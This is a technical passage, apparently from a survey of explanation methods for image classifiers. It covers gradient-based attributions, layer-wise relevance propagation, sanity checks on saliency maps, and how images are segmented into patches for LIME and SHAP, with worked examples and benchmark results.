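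Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a network that already gives "dog" a probability near 1 may have almost no gradient at the pixels of the dog's head.

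One common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. This makes sense for a linear model, where weight times input is exactly what that input adds to the total. But if the file stores black as 0, every black pixel scores 0. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but this map can never highlight the ball.

### Integrated gradients

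Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a whole series of pictures. The series starts from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the photograph $x$. The score of colour value $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the levelled-off function, the gradient between 0 and 2 is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

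In the dog example, $h$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The head's gradient, $0.5 + 0.2\alpha$, averages 0.6 and the body's averages 0.2. These are also the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.8, the difference between the full and the blank picture. The same holds for integrated gradients in general, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

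Completeness lets users check the computation. A program approximates the integral in a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the total is further off, the user can add steps.

Integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values. For example, a function might return the smaller of its two inputs, which move from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the path, so integrated gradients give it the whole score, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

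They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other proofs that lead to the same method, but cautions that each one fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. None of the proofs determines which baseline to use, and the baseline has the same role here as the fill has for patches. With a black baseline, black pixels again score 0.

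Sundararajan and colleagues used pixel scores to explain a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from eye scans. The scores concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive scores around the edge of each lesion and negative scores inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. A single score for a patch covering the whole lesion would have hidden the contrast between edge and interior.

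### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output among the pixels by moving backwards through the network with its own rules instead of derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and stressed that it involves no segmentation. It starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the prediction. Each neuron then passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

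$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between them. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the prediction.

Consider a tiny network with two pixels and two hidden neurons, A and B. Pixel 1 contributes 3 to A and 1 to B, while pixel 2 contributes 1 to each, so A's activation is 4 and B's is 2. The output neuron multiplies A by 2 and B by −1, giving a prediction of 8 − 2 = 6. In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 8 and B receives −2. A passes 6 to pixel 1 and 2 to pixel 2, and B passes −1 to each. Pixel 1 ends with 5 and pixel 2 with 1, which add up to the prediction of 6.

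Multiplying each pixel by its gradient would also give 5 and 1. The basic form of LRP is known to give the same scores as this method in ReLU networks without constant terms. The scores differ in other networks and with other LRP rules.

Keeping the total constant does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that preserves the total but gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. The formula above also fails when its denominator is zero. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and users often choose different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines two such rules to produce pixel maps for networks that classify microscope images of tissue. The maps show evidence for a class in red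 and evidence against it in blue.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious fault if an explanation should describe only how the output depends on the picture, but it matters less to someone studying how a particular network arrives at its output.

### Why pixel maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps often look like television static. The high scores gather loosely around the object, but many fall on pixels that seem arbitrary to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the derivative fluctuates so sharply from one image to a nearly identical one that its value at any single image means little, though they acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision.

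In one experiment, researchers added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph in small steps and recorded the gradient of a single pixel. The first and last pictures looked identical to a person, and the network classified every picture in the sequence correctly, but the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue changed considerably.

A simple function shows how this can happen. The graph of $f(t) = t + 0.002\sin(1000t)$ looks like a straight line, because it never differs from $t$ by more than 0.002. Its derivative is $1 + 2\cos(1000t)$, which varies between −1 and 3. Someone who measured the derivative at one point might conclude that the output falls as $t$ rises.

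SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

For the wavy line, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels the fluctuations almost completely, and averaging 50 copies gives a slope of 1, give or take 0.2. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values. They saw little improvement from using more than 50 copies.

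In a random sample of 200 pictures, SmoothGrad's maps were judged more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. The maps were judged by eye because nobody knows what the correct map should look like. A coherent map is easier to read, but coherence alone is weak evidence that the map describes the network better.

The way a program displays a map also affects how noisy it looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the colour scale includes them, the map can turn almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the gradients at the 99th percentile. They also found that ignoring the signs of the gradients gave clearer maps for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign.

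### Adversarial examples

Evidence that scattered pixels can matter comes from adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but that a classifier labels differently. The gradient shows why they are possible. If every colour value moves by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction raises the score of the wrong class, the score rises by about

$$\delta \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

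A faint pattern across all the pixels can decide a prediction even when each pixel alone has almost no effect. Suppose the average derivative has a size of 0.0001 per brightness level. Changing one pixel by one level in all three colours then moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 150,528 values by one level, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, moves it by about 15, which is usually more than enough to change the label.

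Patch explanations are poorly suited to finding an adversarial pattern, because hiding a patch makes a large change in one place, while the pattern makes a tiny change everywhere. When one patch is hidden, the pattern remains in the rest of the picture, as the sepia tone did in the earlier "retro" example. A gradient map contains information about the pattern, but looks like static to a person. An explanation that accurately shows what the network is sensitive to may therefore be unreadable, and one that shows only recognisable parts may leave out something that affects the network's output.

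However, adversarial examples show what could change a prediction, but not what produced it, since an ordinary photograph does not contain the carefully designed pattern. A network may recognise a dog mainly by its head and still be vulnerable to faint noise.

SmoothGrad averages the network's sensitivity over many noisy versions of a picture instead of measuring it only at the exact picture. This may help show which part of the photograph led to "dog", but it removes the sharp local fluctuations needed to tell whether an invisible change could turn "dog" into "wolf".

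### Scrambling the model's weights

A clean map can also mislead by showing a recognisable object even if the network has learned nothing about it. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of networks with random numbers and found that the maps stayed similar.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the similarity came from the way the researchers had compared the maps. The researchers had ignored the signs of the scores and counted the black background of handwritten digits, where integrated gradients with a black baseline always give 0. About 80% of such a picture is black, so any two maps agree on most of it. Without the black pixels, the rank correlation fell to about 0.4, the value expected from multiplying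 the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, the original measure fell to 0. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown such explanations to be trustworthy, only that this experiment did not discredit them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) then addressed these objections with a broader set of tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they scrambled the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but it learns no real connection between a picture and its label.

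The plain gradient and GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, both passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU to give sharper pictures, produced maps that hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a classifier.

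As the researchers randomised more of the network, the signs in the integrated gradients map scrambled almost at once, but viewers could still make out the bird from the test photograph after several parts were random. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between picture and baseline, so the bird's outline appears even when the gradient is random. A reader who looks only at the map's brightness could mistake this outline for evidence about the network.

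The choice of pictures may explain some of the failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. They built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the picture than an untrained one. In one task, each picture combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that Guided Backprop passes when the task is suitable, and that the tests may be so easy that they fail to separate good methods from bad ones.

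*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises using these tests to rank methods. A map of random noise gets an excellent result because it never resembles the previous map. Scrambling also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, and in one such network the class scores before and after scrambling a layer remained clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore also stay partly the same.

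Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the 30 highest-scored regions in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did much better than plain or integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the scrambling results. But the regions were squares 8 or 15 pixels wide, ranked by their average score, so the experiment tested how well pixel maps rank patches. A map that only traced the main object's edges might also do fairly well. Binder and colleagues would keep the scrambling test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights at all.

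Researchers still check explanation methods by randomising a network's weights and seeing whether the maps change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps did change for every method it tested that leaves the gradient computation unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which designs a network to be explained patch by patch, reports that its maps changed greatly under the same test.

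### Pixel maps for vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, but many current image models are vision transformers. A typical one cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers then mix the tokens, using weights they calculate from the picture. A grid of patches is therefore part of the model's computation, whatever units the explanation uses.

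Many explanations are no finer than this grid. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, scores each of the 196 squares for or against a class. It tests the scores with two deletion runs, one starting from the lowest score and the other from the highest, and subtracts the second run's area from the first's. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its method reached 0.38, compared with 0.34 for a version of LRP.

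A gradient can still be traced back to individual pixels, but the map often shows the outlines of the squares. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to obtain pixel scores without this pattern. They treat each layer as a set of weights that depends on the input, $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $B$ is constant. Its derivative has two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \bigl(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\bigr)X$$

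$L(X)$ describes what the layer does to this input. The other part, which DAVE discards, describes how the layer's weights would change if the input changed slightly, and it can fluctuate wildly. For example, in one dimension, if $L(x) = 1 + 0.002\sin(1000x)$, the weight stays close to 1, but near $x = 1$ the other part swings between about −2 and 2.

The method then rotates the picture by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds a little noise, computes a map and rotates the map back. It averages 50 such maps and multiplies the average by the picture. The dog's features line up across the maps and remain in the average, while the fixed grid ends up at a different angle in each map and blurs out.

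Wróbel and colleagues measured how often the highest-scored location fell inside the right object, here for two of their four standard transformers.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Chefer-LRP (scores patches) | 55.0% | 52.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 53.8% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% |

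The older gradient methods did poorly on both models. A second measure was the share of the total score that falls inside a box drawn around the object. On this measure, DAVE's lead over the patch-level method was much smaller on DeiT-III, at 82.4% to 81.9%, and it fell behind on ViT-B, at 78.6% to 80.8%. The boxes are too crude for this measure to reward fine detail, and it tests agreement with people's idea of the object. In a separate test that removed the lowest-scored pixels first, both models' confidence held up longest with DAVE's ranking.

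DAVE's maps are clean partly because the method removes grid patterns. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they vary little between pictures and so explain little about any one prediction. This is reasonable for someone asking why the model detected a dog in a particular photograph, but would be a mistake for someone investigating whether the model is sensitive to where the squares fall.

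LRP also needs adapting for current models. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 earlier attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that the classic version of LRP could not run on any of the modern ones. A straightforward extension ran but broke the rule that scores add up to the prediction, with totals that were either zero or about three times too large. HiLRP's new rules kept the total within bounds on all five attention-based models in that test. Gradient methods ran on every architecture, but their accuracy at locating the object varied by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a method's good result on one network is a poor guide to its performance on another.

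## How is an image divided into patches?

Removal methods hide patches of an image because hiding single pixels reveals little about a classifier. The simplest approach cuts the image into equal squares. Several algorithms instead group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. More recent methods try to draw patches that match things people can name, such as a dog or a cell nucleus.

### Regular grids

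A grid has only one setting, the number of rows and columns. In the 7 by 7 grid from the earlier example, each square is 32 pixels wide whatever the picture shows, so blur, noise and poor lighting don't affect the division. The squares are all the same size, so none gets a high score merely because it covers more of the picture. For a vision transformer, the user can also line the grid up with the squares the model works on.

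The drawback is that objects rarely fit inside the squares. A dog's eye 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, placed at random in the picture, has only about a one in six chance of lying entirely within one square. Otherwise two or four squares share it, and LIME may understate its effect, as it did with the shape detector described earlier. Methods that hide one square at a time can slide the square in small steps until it covers the whole eye. LIME can't, because it needs patches that do not overlap, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* notes.

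### Quickshift

LIME's default algorithm, Quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. The colours are usually in CIELAB, a system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the version in scikit-image, a popular image-processing library:

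1. The program calculates a density for each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour.
2. It links each pixel to the closest pixel that has a higher density, counting both position and colour in the distance.
3. It removes every link longer than a maximum distance $d_m$, which is 10 by default.
4. Each group of pixels that the remaining links hold together becomes a patch.

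The density of pixel $i$ is

$$P_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|p_i - p_j\|^2 + \|c_i - c_j\|^2}{2k_s^2}\right)$$

where $p$ is a pixel's position, $c$ is its colour, and the sum covers pixels up to $3k_s$ away in each direction. The kernel size $k_s$ is 5 by default. An adjacent pixel of the same colour then adds 0.98 to the density, while an adjacent pixel with a colour difference of 20 adds only 0.0003. A link between those two differently coloured pixels would have a length of about 20, so the program would remove it. This is why Quickshift usually finds sharp boundaries between colours. A third setting, the ratio, controls how much colour matters compared with position.

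Quickshift does worse in areas of even colour, such as a clear sky. The links from any pixel lead to a local peak in density, and each peak produces one patch. In an area of even colour the density is almost constant, so faint camera noise creates many small peaks. In one of Garreau's examples, the default settings split a fairly uniform part of a photograph into 56 patches.

The user also cannot know in advance how many patches Quickshift will produce, and therefore how many scores LIME will have to estimate. Garreau's rule of thumb, derived from a simplified version of the algorithm, is that multiplying both the kernel size and the maximum distance by $\kappa$ divides the number of patches by about $\kappa^2$. If the user doubles a photograph's width and height, doubling both settings should keep the number of patches about the same.

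Real pictures follow the rule only loosely. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) divides a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100 and 200 patches, with maximum distances of 8.69, 4.96 and 3.63. If no other setting changed, the rule predicts that the first reduction in distance would triple the number of patches, but the number only doubled. The rule predicts an increase of 86% for the second reduction, which is close to the actual doubling.

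### SLIC

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five coordinates but lets the user request a number of patches. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) describe its steps in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. For a picture with $N$ pixels and $k$ requested patches, the algorithm first computes a spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/k}$. With 49 patches in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the spacing is $\sqrt{50176/49} = 32$ pixels.

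1. The program places 49 centres on a regular grid, 32 pixels apart.
2. It moves each centre to the spot with the least colour change among the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, so that no centre starts on an edge.
3. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, but considers only centres whose search area of 64 by 64 pixels includes that pixel.
4. It moves each centre to the average position and colour of the pixels assigned to it.
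5. It repeats the assignment and the averaging until the centres hardly move.
6. It attaches any stray pixels, cut off from the rest of their patch, to a neighbouring patch.

Because the search area is limited, the program compares each pixel with only about four centres, so it computes around 200,000 distances in each round instead of almost 2.5 million.

The distance between a pixel and a centre combines colour and position:

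$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $m$ is the compactness, which the user chooses. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a dog's ear lies 20 pixels from a centre in the grass and 24 pixels from a centre in the ear. Its colour differs from the grass centre by 15 and from the ear centre by 3. With a compactness of 10, the distances are

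$$D_{\text{grass}} = \sqrt{15^2 + \left(\tfrac{20}{32}\right)^2 10^2} \approx 16.2, \qquad D_{\text{ear}} = \sqrt{3^2 + \left(\tfrac{24}{32}\right)^2 10^2} \approx 8.1$$

and the pixel joins the ear. With a compactness of 40, they are about 29.2 and 30.1, so the same pixel joins the grass. As the compactness rises, the patches become more and more like the squares of a grid. As it falls, they follow colours more closely but become ragged.

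SLIC works best if objects differ in colour from their surroundings and are not much larger or smaller than the spacing between cluster centres. It will divide a large, evenly coloured dog into several patches because each patch can include only pixels from its centre's search area. It may also merge a small tag on the dog's collar with the fur around it.

### Felzenszwalb's method and watershed

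The graph method that Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004 lets patches differ greatly in size. It starts with every pixel as its own patch, measures the colour difference between each pair of neighbouring pixels, and goes through the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest. If the two pixels belong to different patches $A$ and $B$, it merges the patches when their difference $w$ satisfies

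$$w \le \min\left(\text{Int}(A) + \frac{s}{|A|},\ \text{Int}(B) + \frac{s}{|B|}\right)$$

$\text{Int}(A)$ is the largest difference the algorithm has accepted while building patch $A$, $|A|$ is the number of pixels in it, and $s$ is a scale the user chooses. With a scale of 100, a patch of 50 pixels built from differences of up to 3 allows a difference of up to 5 at its border. If the patch had 1,000 pixels, the limit would be 3.1. Small patches therefore merge easily, while large ones grow only across differences similar to those they already contain. A lawn with varied blades of grass can become a single patch while a smooth object on it stays separate.

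The method suits pictures that combine small details with a large, unimportant background. VisuaLIME's guide calls it the easiest of the standard algorithms to tune, but warns that a badly chosen scale can produce an unintelligible maze. The uneven patch sizes also cause a problem with LIME's default weights, which depend on the fraction of patches that are missing. A copy missing the sky gets the same weight as one missing a patch of 50 pixels. The guide recommends basing the weights on the distance between the original and altered pictures instead.

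Watershed algorithms treat a map of how sharply brightness changes as a landscape, where edges form ridges and areas of uniform brightness form valleys. The program places a chosen number of markers and floods the landscape from each one, starting with the lowest ground. Patch boundaries form where two floods meet. A later version, compact watershed, also penalises distance from the marker, which gives more regular patches. Because the method depends on ridges, it may misplace the boundary between a brown dog and the brown grass behind it.

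The documentation page scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* applies all four algorithms to one portrait of an astronaut.

| Method | Main settings | Does the user choose the number of patches? | Patches in the portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | Kernel size, maximum distance, ratio | No | 695 |
| SLIC | Number of patches, compactness | Approximately | 196 (250 requested) |
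| Felzenszwalb | Scale, minimum size | No | 194 |
| Compact watershed | Number of markers, compactness | Approximately | 256 (250 requested) |

These counts come from example settings, and other settings would give different counts. VisuaLIME's defaults set a target of 250 patches for SLIC and watershed, about five times as many as in a 7 by 7 grid.

### Comparing the patches with human markings

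Schallner and colleagues were among the first to test how much the choice of algorithm affects LIME. They trained a network to recognise malaria in microscope images of blood cells and selected 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite. For the 85 images that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's highest-scored patch with the region people had marked as relevant. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

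Quickshift with its usual settings averaged 0.52, while Felzenszwalb's method averaged 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. However, Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other three methods to maximise the same coefficient, apparently on the same images. Tuning Quickshift in this way raised its average to 0.89, a larger gain than they got by switching from tuned Quickshift to any of the others. The results for Felzenszwalb's method also varied much more than those for SLIC, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.01.

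The highest values are surprisingly close to 1 for regions that people marked by hand, possibly because the calculation also counted agreement on the background, which would favour any small patch. Even a correctly measured match would show only that the patch agreed with people, who might be wrong about what the network used. Schallner and colleagues expected the ranking to change with other images. Compact watershed produces small, even patches, which suit a single parasite but might do poorly on large, irregular features.

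### Patches that match objects

An algorithm that uses only colour and position may split a black-and-white dog into several patches or merge a brown dog with brown grass. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replace such algorithms with Segment Anything, a neural network trained on a large image collection to outline objects and their parts. Their method, DSEG-LIME, changes only how LIME divides an image into patches.

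The program lays a grid of 32 by 32 points over the picture, and Segment Anything proposes masks for whatever lies at those points. Each mask is a list of the pixels it covers. The masks overlap (for example, one may cover a dog and another just its ear), and some areas may have no mask. Three steps turn the masks into patches that LIME can use.

First, the program discards masks of fewer than 500 pixels, about half a square of the 7 by 7 grid. It then arranges the others in a hierarchy by calculating what share of one mask lies inside another:

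$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

If the dog's mask has 12,000 pixels and the ear's mask has 800, of which 780 lie inside the dog's, then 97.5% of the ear's mask lies inside the dog's, but only 6.5% of the dog's mask lies inside the ear's. The program therefore places the ear below the dog in the hierarchy. By default it keeps only the top level, so the whole dog becomes one patch. It then assigns every area without a mask to the nearest patch, because LIME needs every pixel to belong to a patch. This can attach a strip of grass to the dog.

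The user can ask for a second round, in which the program splits the highest-scored patches into their parts and runs LIME again. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a classifier labelled an animal that was half horse and half zebra as "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first round highlighted the whole animal, and the second highlighted its striped parts. For a photograph of a banana, both rounds gave the same explanation because Segment Anything had found no parts within the banana.

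#### Automatic tests of DSEG-LIME

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 pictures, 97 real and three computer-generated, using EfficientNetB4, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce about as many patches as Segment Anything, which averaged 21 per picture. LIME used 256 altered copies, and each explanation highlighted at most three patches.

The deletion check hid the highlighted patches, and an explanation passed if the predicted class changed. The preservation check hid everything else, and an explanation passed if the class stayed the same. Incremental deletion was the deletion test described earlier, except that it stopped once the predicted class changed. The results with plain LIME were as follows.

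| Source of patches | Deletion check passed (higher is better) | Preservation check passed (higher is better) | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Share of picture highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

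DSEG-LIME had a large lead in the deletion check, but watershed did slightly better in the preservation check, and both SLIC and watershed did better in incremental deletion. The incremental deletion result depended on the version of LIME. With three variants, including GLIME and BayLIME, DSEG-LIME's value fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while the values for SLIC and watershed barely changed. The patches were the same, so the scoring method affected this result more than the segmentation did.

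The lead in the deletion check probably comes in part from hiding whole objects. If one patch covers a dog, hiding that patch removes the whole dog. If SLIC divides the dog among five patches, an explanation limited to three leaves part of the dog visible, and the classifier may still recognise it. Matching the number of patches doesn't remove this advantage. The highlighted area was also about 40% larger than with Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method or watershed, although area alone cannot explain the lead over SLIC.

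DSEG-LIME seems to be better at finding the object whose removal changes the prediction than at finding which of its parts matter. Its two-round version highlighted parts of objects, covering 16% of the picture on average. It passed the deletion check on 45 pictures, only six more than SLIC, and the preservation check on 63, against 74 for SLIC.

Segment Anything can also fail to divide an image. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as one patch, which left LIME with nothing to compare. SLIC still produced usable patches for that photograph. Knab and colleagues therefore do not recommend their method where finding meaningful patches requires specialist knowledge.

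#### Explain Any Concept

Explain Any Concept, a method from 2023, also gets its patches from Segment Anything but scores them with Shapley values instead of LIME. It uses the classifier's internal representations, so it doesn't work with every model. Knab and colleagues compared it with DSEG-LIME on 50 pictures with a ResNet classifier. Explain Any Concept passed the deletion check on 38 pictures and the preservation check on 35, while DSEG-LIME passed them on 27 and 20. It also highlighted less of the picture, 11% compared with 25% for DSEG-LIME.

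This comparison is useful because both methods used the same source of patches. It shows again that good outlines do not guarantee good scores. The better results took 327 seconds of computing time per picture instead of 8.

### Patches drawn for experts

People who use explanations of specialised images often know which units they want. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's usual patches fail on many medical images, and on photographs that are noisy or show one object partly hiding another. Its method lets users draw regions by hand or supply existing outlines, and an algorithm then divides these regions into smaller patches.

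In pathology, the natural unit is often the cell nucleus, because doctors look for abnormal nuclei when they diagnose cancer. *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues, 2021) describes Sharp-LIME, which uses nuclei as the patches for LIME. The patch outlines can come from existing annotations, a neural network trained to find nuclei, or a pathologist who wants to ask about a particular area.

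Sharp-LIME divides the background, which is everything outside the nuclei, into nine squares. A single background patch would be so much larger than any nucleus that it could get a high score because of its size alone. The squares reduce this problem but don't solve it, since each is still much larger than a nucleus.

Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects tumours in microscope images of breast tissue. The average score was 0.022 for the nuclei of tumour cells and −0.018 for the background squares. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, so many tumour nuclei must have scored below zero. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, almost all the scores were about zero, as they should be.

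Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed somewhat more with Sharp-LIME than with standard LIME. The rank correlation between the runs' full lists of scores was 0.18 for Sharp-LIME and 0.015 for LIME, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement about the top patch was higher, at 0.62 for Sharp-LIME and 0.38 for LIME on a different measure that also has a maximum of 1. A user could therefore have some confidence in the highest-scored nucleus but very little in the order of the rest. Three of five experts found Sharp-LIME easier to understand than LIME and GradCAM, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

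Choosing nuclei as units also limits what an explanation can show. If the network relied on how tissue fibres run between the cells, the nine background squares could show only roughly where the relevant fibres are. If it relied on the spacing between nuclei, hiding them one at a time might produce many small scores that don't reveal that spacing mattered.

### Nested shapes

MorphoSHAP (Prabhakaran and colleagues, September 2026) divides a picture into units based on its light and dark areas, without using a second neural network to outline objects. It builds a Tree of Shapes, a hierarchy in which any two shapes are either separate or nested. For a greyscale picture, the program finds the connected areas that are darker than a given brightness level and those that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. It repeats this at other levels.

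In an image of a white clock face with black numerals on a dark wall, the face at a high brightness level is a bright area with holes where the numerals are. Filling the holes gives a complete disc. At a low level, each numeral is a separate dark area, so the tree contains the disc with the numerals inside it. The full tree would have far too many nearly identical shapes, so the program goes through them by size and discards any that overlap by more than 50% with those it has already kept.

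Each remaining shape gets one of eight size labels and a name such as circle, rectangle or elongated. One version of the method names shapes by fixed rules, under which a shape is elongated if it is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, and a circle if its circularity exceeds 0.82. Circularity is usually defined as $4\pi \times \text{area}/\text{perimeter}^2$, which is 1 for a perfect circle and about 0.79 for a square. The main experiments used a small neural network to name the shapes instead. On photographs of traffic signs, the method found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of cases with the network and 57% with the rules.

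A program can use these shared names to count how often a small circle supports the same class across hundreds of photographs. For round, smooth galaxies, the highest-scored shape was a circle in 64% of cases. Such summaries need care, because the paper reports the share of rectangles for street signs as 46.2% in its text but 10.0% in the accompanying table.

MorphoSHAP scores the shapes with Kernel SHAP, using 1,024 altered copies and grey as the fill. Because shapes can lie inside one another, a pixel stays visible if any visible shape contains it. Suppose a clock's disc contains its numerals, and a classifier gives "clock" a probability of 0.1 when both are hidden, 0.4 when only the numerals are visible and 0.9 when the disc is visible. Marking the numerals as hidden has no effect while the disc is visible, since the disc includes their pixels. The numerals therefore add 0.3 if they are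 revealed first and nothing if they are revealed second, so their Shapley value is 0.15. The disc adds 0.8 if it is first and 0.5 if it is second, for a value of 0.65. The method never tests a clock face without its numerals, so their low score doesn't show that they hardly matter.

#### Automatic tests of MorphoSHAP

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods on five image collections, averaging the results over three classifiers. One of the other methods was Kernel SHAP, which used the same number of copies but had 50 SLIC patches as its units.

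| Images | Insertion area, shapes (higher is better) | Insertion area, SLIC | Deletion area, shapes (lower is better) | Deletion area, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.876 | 0.736 | 0.126 | 0.223 |
| Satellite images | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.364 |
| Galaxies | 0.876 | 0.776 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| Birds on land or water | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| Tissue | 0.820 | 0.445 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

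Nested shapes did better than SLIC patches in every comparison but one, where the two were practically equal. MorphoSHAP was also faster, taking 0.13 seconds per photograph instead of 0.82. Its lead was smaller over hierarchical Shapley methods, which divide a picture into progressively smaller regions. Those methods achieved better deletion areas than MorphoSHAP on the galaxy and tissue images.

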